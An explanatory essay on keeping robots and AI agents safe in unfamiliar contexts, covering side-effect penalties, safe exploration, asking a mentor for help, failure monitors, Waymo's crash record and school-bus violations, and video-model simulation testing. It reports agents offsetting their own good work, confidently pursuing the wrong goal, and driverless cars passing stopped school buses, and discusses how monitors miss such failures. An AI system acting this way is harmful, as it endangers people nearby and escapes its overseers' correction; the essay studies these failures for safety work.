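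Whether it is acceptable to turn off a robot's motors and let it fall depends on the surroundings. In an empty test area, the fall may damage only the robot. Beside a patient's bed, the robot could land on the patient. But if its hand is crushing someone's arm, leaving every motor on may be worse than letting it fall.

Engineers can also use a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power goes off. A humanoid could crouch or sit down first, or a protective policy could keep it upright while people move away. This takes time, and it may not work if a motor, a sensor or the software has failed. The physical brake that Barez recommends would therefore have to do more than cut the power to protect people near a humanoid.

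Existing safety standards largely do not address this problem. BSI, the British standards body, explained in a notice for a new standard that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. The standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. Prather also lists dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards do not cover, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM.

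The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs, wheels or something else. As of June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft still under expert review. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Because the standard covers industrial sites, it will not specify how a humanoid should stop in a home or hospital.

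### Penalties measured against doing nothing

Researchers in AI alignment met the same difficulty in a more abstract form. They wanted a way to discourage harmful side effects without listing every possible one, such as each object that a cleaning robot might break. One approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

r − β d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Doing nothing seems a natural baseline because it appears to have no side effects.

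*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures harm by the options an action removes. Let R(s; x) be a number between 0 and 1 that says how easily the agent can reach state x from state s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N states:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

In a simple case, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach and 0 for the others. If the vase is intact in half of the states, breaking it makes those states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Moving the vase incurs no penalty because the agent can move it back.

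The result depends heavily on the baseline. The table shows four that researchers have considered.

| Baseline state | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent interferes with changes that other people make |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work after finishing a task |
| The state if the agent does nothing at this step | Harm goes unpenalised where doing nothing would be worse |
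| The same, with both outcomes simulated into the future | The agent has no reason to prevent a delayed harm that it has already set in motion |

The second problem is called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt just before the vase would fall and break. In the baseline, where the robot never acts, the vase breaks. If the robot puts the vase back on the belt after earning its reward, the vase breaks and the difference from the baseline disappears.

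Comparing each action with doing nothing at the same step avoids this. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so putting it back counts as harm. But according to the paper, this baseline fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

This happens because the agent can reach hardly any useful states after a crash, so R(s′; x) in the formula is close to zero for nearly all of them. Spilling the coffee then causes almost no further loss of reachability, even though a careful driver would have avoided both the crash and the spill.

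Under the same baseline, a stationary robotaxi that does nothing at this step receives zero penalty, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it, because s and s′ are identical. Simulating the future does not change this, because both simulations begin with the same stationary car.

Simulation helps with some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* examines "inaction rollouts", which use a model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent took an action and then did nothing.

 

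Suppose a robot has to open a door to do its job, and a draught will later knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) therefore recommends comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had followed the baseline from the start.

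That would also help with the car. If the agent had never acted, the car would still be in its parking space with the coffee in its cup, so the penalty would count the spill. It would count the ambulance's delay too, because a taxi that had stayed in its depot would not have been in the way. But offsetting would return, and the robot may again put the vase back on the belt.

*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, considers a compromise in which the comparison covers a limited period. An agent could then offset its effects within that period, and might still ignore harm that appears later. The review suggests this may be acceptable because some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door after walking through it.

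Designers could also replace inaction with another default, such as keeping the car in its lane and slowing down. The car would then get round the bend, and the penalty could count the spilled coffee. But this default could stop a taxi in front of an ambulance, so they would have to make the default depend on context as well.

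## What should a robot do when it does not recognise its context?

Every default action considered so far, including standing still, suits some contexts and does harm in others. A robot that does not recognise its context could try an action and see what happens, but this works only if it can recover from the result.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot tell them apart by observation until it has chosen, and by then it cannot reverse the choice.

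Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. In an ergodic world, a robot that falls down the stairs can always get back up and carry on.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that they eventually act as well as is possible from wherever they then are. Let V*(h) be the highest expected future reward after a history h, and V^π(h) the expected future reward of the agent's policy π, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is asymptotically optimal if

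V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history grows, with probability 1, in every environment of a very broad class. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones whose rules change over time. The agent gets no restarts.

This standard ignores early mistakes, even fatal ones, since an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. Even so, Cohen and colleagues proved that for any event E, an agent that meets the standard will with probability 1 reach a point where E either has happened or is no longer accessible. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its ordinary abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

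Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step by carrying boxes along a landing at the top of some stairs. It has never driven over the edge, so its experience doesn't rule out that doing so would earn 1 per step from then on. If that were true, a robot that never tried would earn half of what it could, forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal in every world, the robot has to drive over the edge at some point. If it survives without getting the reward, the reward might still come on the second attempt, or the third, so it has to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and below 1% after 500.

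The proof relies on Cohen and colleagues' "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the real environment earns nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent that had found such a course would have no reason to experiment. Even if the assumption is false, the leading algorithms explore in this way if they meet the standard or a weaker version that requires optimal behaviour only on average over time.

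### Which possibilities are worth testing?

The robot on the landing has to risk the stairs only because its designers required it to perform well even in worlds that nobody believes in. If they gave those worlds a tiny probability instead, the robot would stay where it was. It would no longer be asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he was similarly sensible not to test it.

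They give an example of an agent that weighs possibilities in this way. A safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 before some unknown date and 1 afterwards, and there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Future rewards lose 10% of their value per step. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already works, and trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever work falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should stop exploring.

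This answers the most far-fetched cases, but a household robot also faces many ordinary uncertainties, such as whether a glass shelf will hold a heavy pan. An agent that weighs the possibilities, as in the epistemic POMDP, depends on the probabilities its designers gave it. If it rates every test as too risky, it may never discover a better way to work. The theorem therefore allows for robots that learn safely, but no one can promise that they will eventually be optimal in every conceivable environment, however dangerous.

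### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It either takes the action that looks best according to its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because Mentee starts with a limited amount to learn, the probability that it hands over control falls to zero over time. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, provided it gives little weight to the very distant future and its initial beliefs do not rule out the true environment or the mentor's actual policy.

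Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Three other agents explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee avoided the traps by leaving exploration to the mentor, which it did in about 7% of steps, and earned more than the mentor and the other three agents. Despite the theorem, they warn that Mentee could still reach a disastrous state when it acts on its own beliefs, if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

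### What asking for help can guarantee

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut sets out a research agenda for building agents that detect when a situation is unfamiliar and then ask for help or take a cautious fallback action. He gives the example of a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered worktops. When it first meets a vase, nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Including vases in training would settle this case, but other unfamiliar situations will always arise, and constant human supervision would be impractical for large numbers of robots.

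Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out what asking a mentor for help could guarantee. They measure an agent by its chance of completing T steps without a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. This is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of success minus its own.

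The agent can learn from earlier answers only if similar situations call for similar actions. Let x be the current situation, x′ an earlier one, m(x) the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in x. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars measure the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. They call this local generalisation. It means that copying what the mentor did in a slightly different situation is at most slightly more dangerous than doing what the mentor would do now.

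They prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps, approaching zero, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations lie along a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own right action, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help in any other. With L = 1, a wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. If the agent asks 100 times in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. It is wrong about half the time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about four in a million.

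To rule this out, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent can then use a standard learning algorithm to propose an action at each step. It follows the proposal if the mentor took the same action in an earlier situation within a distance ε of the current one, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The agent may therefore ask even in a familiar situation, if it has not seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar one.

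In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues show that the agent's total expected risk over all steps exceeds the mentor's by at most LεR, where R is a limit on the learning algorithm's expected number of mistakes. Each mistake can add at most Lε to the risk because a similar case supports the action. For example, if L is 0.1, ε is 0.01 and the algorithm makes 20 mistakes, the added risk is at most 2 percentage points. A smaller ε reduces the risk each mistake can add but increases the number of requests.

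### How many requests?

Plaut and colleagues choose ε so that the added risk and the share of steps with a request both approach zero as T grows. If n numbers describe a situation, their limit on the number of requests grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table shows the resulting share of steps with a request, omitting constant factors that depend on the task.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a request, T = 1 million | Steps until the share is 1% |
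|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

At ten decisions a second, a trillion steps would take about 3,200 years. These figures come from an upper limit, and a real robot might need far fewer requests. But the guarantee is still weak when a situation has many relevant features, as almost any camera image does.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that have to earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in environments without resets where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average shortfall in reward per step, compared with the mentor, approaches zero, and so does its rate of requests to the mentor. The agent and mentor start in the same place and follow their own paths, so if the agent falls into a trap, all the reward it loses there counts towards its shortfall. The standard that Cohen and colleagues studied would not count that loss.

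Both papers make the demanding assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every request before the agent has to act. The policy may be imperfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance may also be about 5%.

The assumption about similarity may be harder to satisfy on a robot. A wheel one centimetre before the edge of the top step of a staircase and a wheel one centimetre past it are close together in space, but only the first is safe. Local generalisation requires a description of the situation in which these positions are far apart. The agent does not need to know this description or the value of L, but it must be able to measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones. The proof requires this measurement to be perfect, which Plaut considers unrealistic.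 He also lists near misses as an open problem, because they involve harmless and disastrous situations that are almost identical.

### Acting cautiously alone

If no mentor is available, an agent can abstain by following a fallback policy. Plaut describes a 2026 result by Liaw and Plaut for an agent that has a trained task policy and must decide at each step whether to use it. Abstaining always earns 0. Using the policy earns a positive reward in familiar situations but may earn a very negative one elsewhere, and the agent learns the reward only if it uses the policy. The algorithm starts from situations like those in training and tests the policy only within a limited distance of them. It stops using the policy wherever the results are bad enough. Its average shortfall against the best possible choices approaches zero if rewards change gradually from one situation to the next and situations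 are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The guarantee depends on the fallback being equally safe in every context. Stopping a taxi in front of an ambulance would have a reward below 0, so a robot would also have to learn when its fallback is dangerous.

Language models can abstain to some extent without new training. Plaut reports an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) in which 12 language models used software tools in 144 simulated tasks. Instructions about when to quit raised average safety scores by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not test instructions that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. Quitting a software task is also simpler than stopping a robot partway through lifting a pan.

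### Avoiding known dangers in new places

A robot that has met a danger in simulation should not need a mentor to recognise it elsewhere. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether agents trained in only a few environments could apply this knowledge in new ones. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent had to reach a green goal without stepping on a red lava square. In the harder version, it saw only the squares around it and uncovered the map as it moved. The researchers counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

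DQN agents still stepped on lava in new grids, even after training on 1,000 grids. Kenton and colleagues tried two simple changes. First, they trained nine networks separately and averaged their predictions of each action's value. Second, they added a blocker, a network trained to recognise actions that lead straight into lava. If the blocker rejected the agent's first choice, the agent tried its next best, and the run ended if no action passed. Both changes significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. In one example, the agent would have stepped on lava if it had followed one of the nine networks, but not if it had followed their average. With more than 100 training grids, the blocker reduced the number of grids that agents solved, possibly because it rejected too many safe actions.

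Ensembles did not significantly reduce catastrophes in a simplified version of CoinRun where the only danger was falling into lava. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, explains that a jump can take about five steps to land and that the agent cannot change course in mid-air. Combining several agents' choices at each step may also produce a sequence of movements that none of them would have made alone, such as a weak run-up. Many robot movements have the same problem because an arm or a vehicle keeps its momentum from one decision to the next.

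Kenton and colleagues then used the ensemble to predict catastrophes so that an agent could call for human help. They combined the average of five agents' predicted returns with a measure of how much those predictions differed. After training on ten levels, including this measure improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. But one step before the agent lands in lava, it is already in the air, so a warning comes too late for a human to save it.

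### Confident and wrong

Asking for help when unsure also fails if the agent is confident but wrong. In the original CoinRun experiment, agents learned to run to the right-hand wall and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such agents the option of asking for help. Help consistently improved their performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin could not make the agent less certain.

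Plaut describes later CoinRun experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which a request for help handed control to the mentor for the rest of the level. Two of the simplest methods worked best. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. In the other, it asked with the same fixed probability at every step. Ensembles and another established method for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. The networks in an ensemble may all have learned to run right, in which case their outputs would agree wherever the coin was.

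Asking for help at a fixed rate works because an agent that has missed the coin usually keeps going for longer. If it has a 1% chance of asking at each step, it has an 18% chance of asking within 20 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Plaut points out that this only helps because running to the wall does no harm. A kitchen robot that puts a knife in a low cupboard has already created a danger before it has run long enough to be likely to ask.

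Confidence can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. For the models trained for chat, the probabilities did not match how often the models were right, but they still helped to predict which answers were correct. Suppose a model is 90% confident in all its right answers and 80% confident in all its wrong ones. Neither figure matches how often it is right, but a threshold of 85% would catch every mistake. If it were 90% confident in both, no threshold would work. Before engineers rely on confidence to trigger a request, they need to check that confidence drops during the failures that matter most, including those where the robot skilfully pursues the wrong aim.

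### Detecting failure during operation

A monitor outside the policy can look for signs of failure that do not depend on the policy's own confidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, which needs no recordings of failures. It works with policies that predict a short series of actions, then predict a new series before the first has finished. Sentinel measures how much the two predictions differ where they overlap. Large differences suggest that the robot is behaving erratically. A vision-language model separately checks whether the robot is making progress on the task.

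An agent that runs steadily towards the wrong wall would pass the first check, since its plans agree with one another. The second check could detect the error only if the vision-language model is more accurate about the task than the policy is. It might also detect the error too late, because a lack of progress takes time to become visible.

Two rates describe how well any such monitor works. The detection rate is the share of failing runs in which it raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it raises one. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises both. The usefulness of a monitor with, for example, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% still depends on how often the robot fails.

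| Share of runs that fail | Alarms in 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real | Failures missed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 67% | 10 |
| 1% | About 59 | 15% | 1 |
| 0.1% | About 51 | 2% | 0.1 |

As the robot improves, almost all alarms become false, and the people who answer them may stop checking carefully. A robot with a better policy therefore needs a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate. The monitor's error rates can also change in a new building, because it may not have been trained on anything similar.

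### Helpers who are too few or too slow

False alarms also use up the helpers' time. Suppose each robot asks for help once an hour and a helper needs three minutes on average per request. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, gives these waits.

| Robots per helper | Share of the helper's time in use | Average wait before the helper responds |
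|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

With 20 robots, the queue would keep growing. Assuming that requests arrive at random is also optimistic, because an unfamiliar event can affect many robots at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. If ten robots that share a helper all request help at the same time, the last waits 27 minutes. Companies therefore need enough helpers for the worst hour, or a way to answer many similar requests with one decision.

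Plaut accepts that people may respond too slowly and that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. He argues that, at least where the stakes are high, nobody should deploy agents that people cannot supervise even partly. He also expects that there will be commercial pressure to deploy them anyway, which is one reason he studies how agents can be cautious without help.

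Even an attentive helper is too slow for some decisions. If the helper takes ten seconds to respond, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time, and a humanoid that has begun to fall may have less than a second to recover. These cases need an automatic response, such as switching to a protective policy when a safety estimate drops. Human help is better suited to decisions that the robot can postpone. A delivery robot can ask about an unlit corridor at the entrance, where it can wait without blocking anyone, but halfway down it may have no safe place to stop.

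## How can a robot be shown safe where it has not been tested?

Before a delivery robot starts work in a building, someone has to decide that it is safe enough, usually based on a record of trials. That evidence is stronger when there are more trials and when they more closely resemble the situations the robot will meet.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, for large n. So after 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This means that a robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure.

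This limit applies to the average over situations drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose the 300 trials were deliveries in a hospital where a child is in the corridor 0.5% of the time, and the robot fails whenever a child is there but never otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit. But there is a 22% chance that none of the trials involved a child, and then the record contains no information about how the robot behaves around children. If the hospital moves the robot to a children's ward where a child is in the corridor during a third of deliveries, it will fail in a third of them.

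The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the 300 deliveries took place in ten buildings, and the main danger is a layout that confuses the robot, then there have effectively been only ten trials. A record of no failures in ten buildings is consistent with failures in up to 26% of new buildings, even if the ten were typical. A software update raises a similar problem, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. Engineers may have good reasons to think the update changed nothing important, but the old trials cannot confirm it.

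Testing whether a harm is rare takes many trials. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

### Replacing "safe everywhere" with a narrower claim

No feasible number of trials could support a claim of safety in every context, so engineers usually claim safety only within a stated operational design domain, the conditions in which they have designed the system to work. For the hospital robot, these might be dry indoor floors, lit corridors at least two metres wide, speeds up to one metre per second, and no children's wards. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe within that domain.

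A safety case can cover a corridor that nobody has tested. Suppose the robot has a top speed of one metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and brakes at one metre per second squared. At top speed it travels 0.3 metres before it brakes and 0.5 metres while braking, so it stops within 0.8 metres. If it detects everyone from two metres away, it can stop in time in any corridor in the domain, including new ones. Even on a wet floor where the brakes worked half as well, it would stop within 1.3 metres.

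The physics carries over to new corridors much better than the claim about detection, because detection depends on a learned system and on lighting, clothing and posture. A person may also step out of a doorway half a metre ahead of the robot. The engineers could add a rule that the robot slows down near doorways, but the argument would then depend on the robot recognising doorways. Writing out the argument at least helps the engineers identify which steps need more trials.

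The robot must also recognise when it has left its domain, which requires a monitor like those that check for failures during operation. A domain usually specifies places, speeds and weather, but not everything the robot could encounter there. The safety case therefore still depends on a general claim about whatever happens within the domain.

### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo's robotaxis are the largest public test of such claims. They are Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), Level 4 vehicles do all the driving themselves, but only in restricted areas or conditions.

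*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides on a major change, such as new software, a wider domain or the removal of the human operator from the car. Waymo assesses whether the change would create an unreasonable risk, using expert judgement and several kinds of evidence, including scenario tests. If the answer is unclear, it delays the change. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company's first public driverless service ran in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix on roads with limits of up to 45 miles per hour. Waymo applied the scenario tests again before starting driverless services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, although the cars used the same hardware and software configurations.

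By November 2025, when Waymo announced driverless operations in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, it described this step as routine. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that in each new city Waymo compares its cars' driving with an established baseline and looks for unusual local characteristics. It adjusts the software if necessary, then checks it on real roads and in simulation. In four later cities, Waymo offered the first driverless rides to its own employees.

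This procedure fits the problem well because it treats a new city as a possible distribution shift and checks for differences. It can find only differences that appear during the local driving or that someone thinks to simulate.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes in three cities, and the last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to those cities.

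| City | Driverless miles | Human benchmark, serious-injury crashes per million miles | Highest rate consistent with Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The record clearly beats the benchmark in Los Angeles and narrowly beats it in Austin. Atlanta's clean record is too short to show that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries there, although it would be odd if they did much worse than elsewhere. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be judged sooner. In Atlanta, the cars had about seven crashes involving any injury, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 55.

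IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

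These are impressive results for the roads where the cars drove. But Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the data come only from urban roads the company had already mapped. The comparisons also count only crashes, and a car can do something dangerous many times before anyone is hurt.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its side, close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million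 a week, and inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The features were old, but they had not caused this behaviour before the August release, so the 100 million miles up to July provided no evidence about it.

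Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between late September and mid-November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a later statement by Waymo's safety chief that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means at least 2,000, the cars had at least 14,000 encounters in those seven weeks, and police cited them in at most about one in 1,200. Testers would need about 3,600 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare at least once. A staged test in which the car seems to be blocking the bus might reveal the fault in an afternoon, but someone would first have to think of combining the two features.

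Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. But by late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall.

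One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to preliminary NTSB findings, the software had stopped and requested help, as a cautious agent should, but the worker's answer was wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

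In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If its cars met 2,000 buses a week over 20 school weeks, zero citations would put the citation rate below about one in 13,000 encounters. That would be an improvement, though citations miss violations that no camera or police officer recorded.

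In a separate case, a Waymo car hit a child near her school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, after she ran out from behind a double-parked car. The company said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison covers only the reaction after the child appeared, so it doesn't show whether 17 miles per hour was too fast. NHTSA is also investigating how the company intends its cars to behave near schools at the start and end of the day, which bears on that question.

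### Shrinking the domain

When a system fails inside its domain, the quickest remedy is often to make the domain smaller. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps while it worked on the software. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones.

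Panigrahi, of Waymo, told Fast Company (2025) that freeways look much more alike across states than surface streets do, so freeway driving should spread to new cities faster. That may be true of ordinary freeway driving, but if the roads and the software are alike, the faults will be too. Waymo's cars entered closed zones in both Arizona and California.

Waymo resumed freeway rides after making changes, but the problem returned. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026)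 reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo still runs driverless rides on surface streets in 15 metropolitan areas.

An operational design domain is only a prediction about where a system will be safe. The November ban corrected one such prediction, prompted by incidents on public roads near construction workers.

### Testing inside a video model

Simulators can test robots in some of these situations without endangering anyone, but conventional ones need engineers to build every object and model its physics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead used Veo 2, a model that produces video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. The model takes the current images from a robot's four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, and generates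 the images that should follow. The policy uses these images in place of real ones to choose its next movements, which go back into the video model, and the loop runs for eight seconds.

The researchers first compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot under familiar conditions, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each video generated by the simulator showed a success, and the researchers ran the same combinations on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but success rates were lower in simulation than on the real robots.

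To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers used an image editor to alter the opening picture, adding a coloured cloth as a background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would harm performance least, a new background more, and a new object most. In many of the failures with new objects, the robot appeared to carry out the wrong task smoothly. For example, when the instruction named a pink brush, the robot reached for a familiar banana.

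Choromanski and colleagues measured the simulator's ranking errors by the real difference in success rate between policies it ranked in the wrong order. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 40%, 45% and 20%. It has reversed the top two, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. Each of those two policies has a worst error of 0.10 and the third has none, so the average is about 0.07. Across the different kinds of change, the best policy scored 0.06 on this measure, where 0 is perfect. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

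A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are right. If the simulator predicted exactly half of every real success rate, the correlation would still be 1. The method is therefore much better suited to choosing between policies, or to finding which changes need attention, than to showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time. It was also less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all the policies did badly on them.

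The team then searched for unsafe behaviour. A language model filtered proposed scenes and kept those that contained a hazard, were ambiguous, and could be judged only from the picture and the request together. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was close to the block, and the robot's gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

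A simulated failure is useful even if the simulator is unreliable, because engineers can check it on a real robot, carefully and with props. A simulated success is much harder to check. Ten thousand runs without a failure would put the failure rate inside the simulator below 0.03%, but they could not reveal a danger that the simulator never generates. The video model is unreliable at simulating contact between small objects and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. Its eight-second simulations are also too short to show the effects of a slow leak or a pan left on a stove. The paper confirms examples of unsafe behaviour but does not estimate how many dangers the search missed.

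### Rules for moving a robot to a new use

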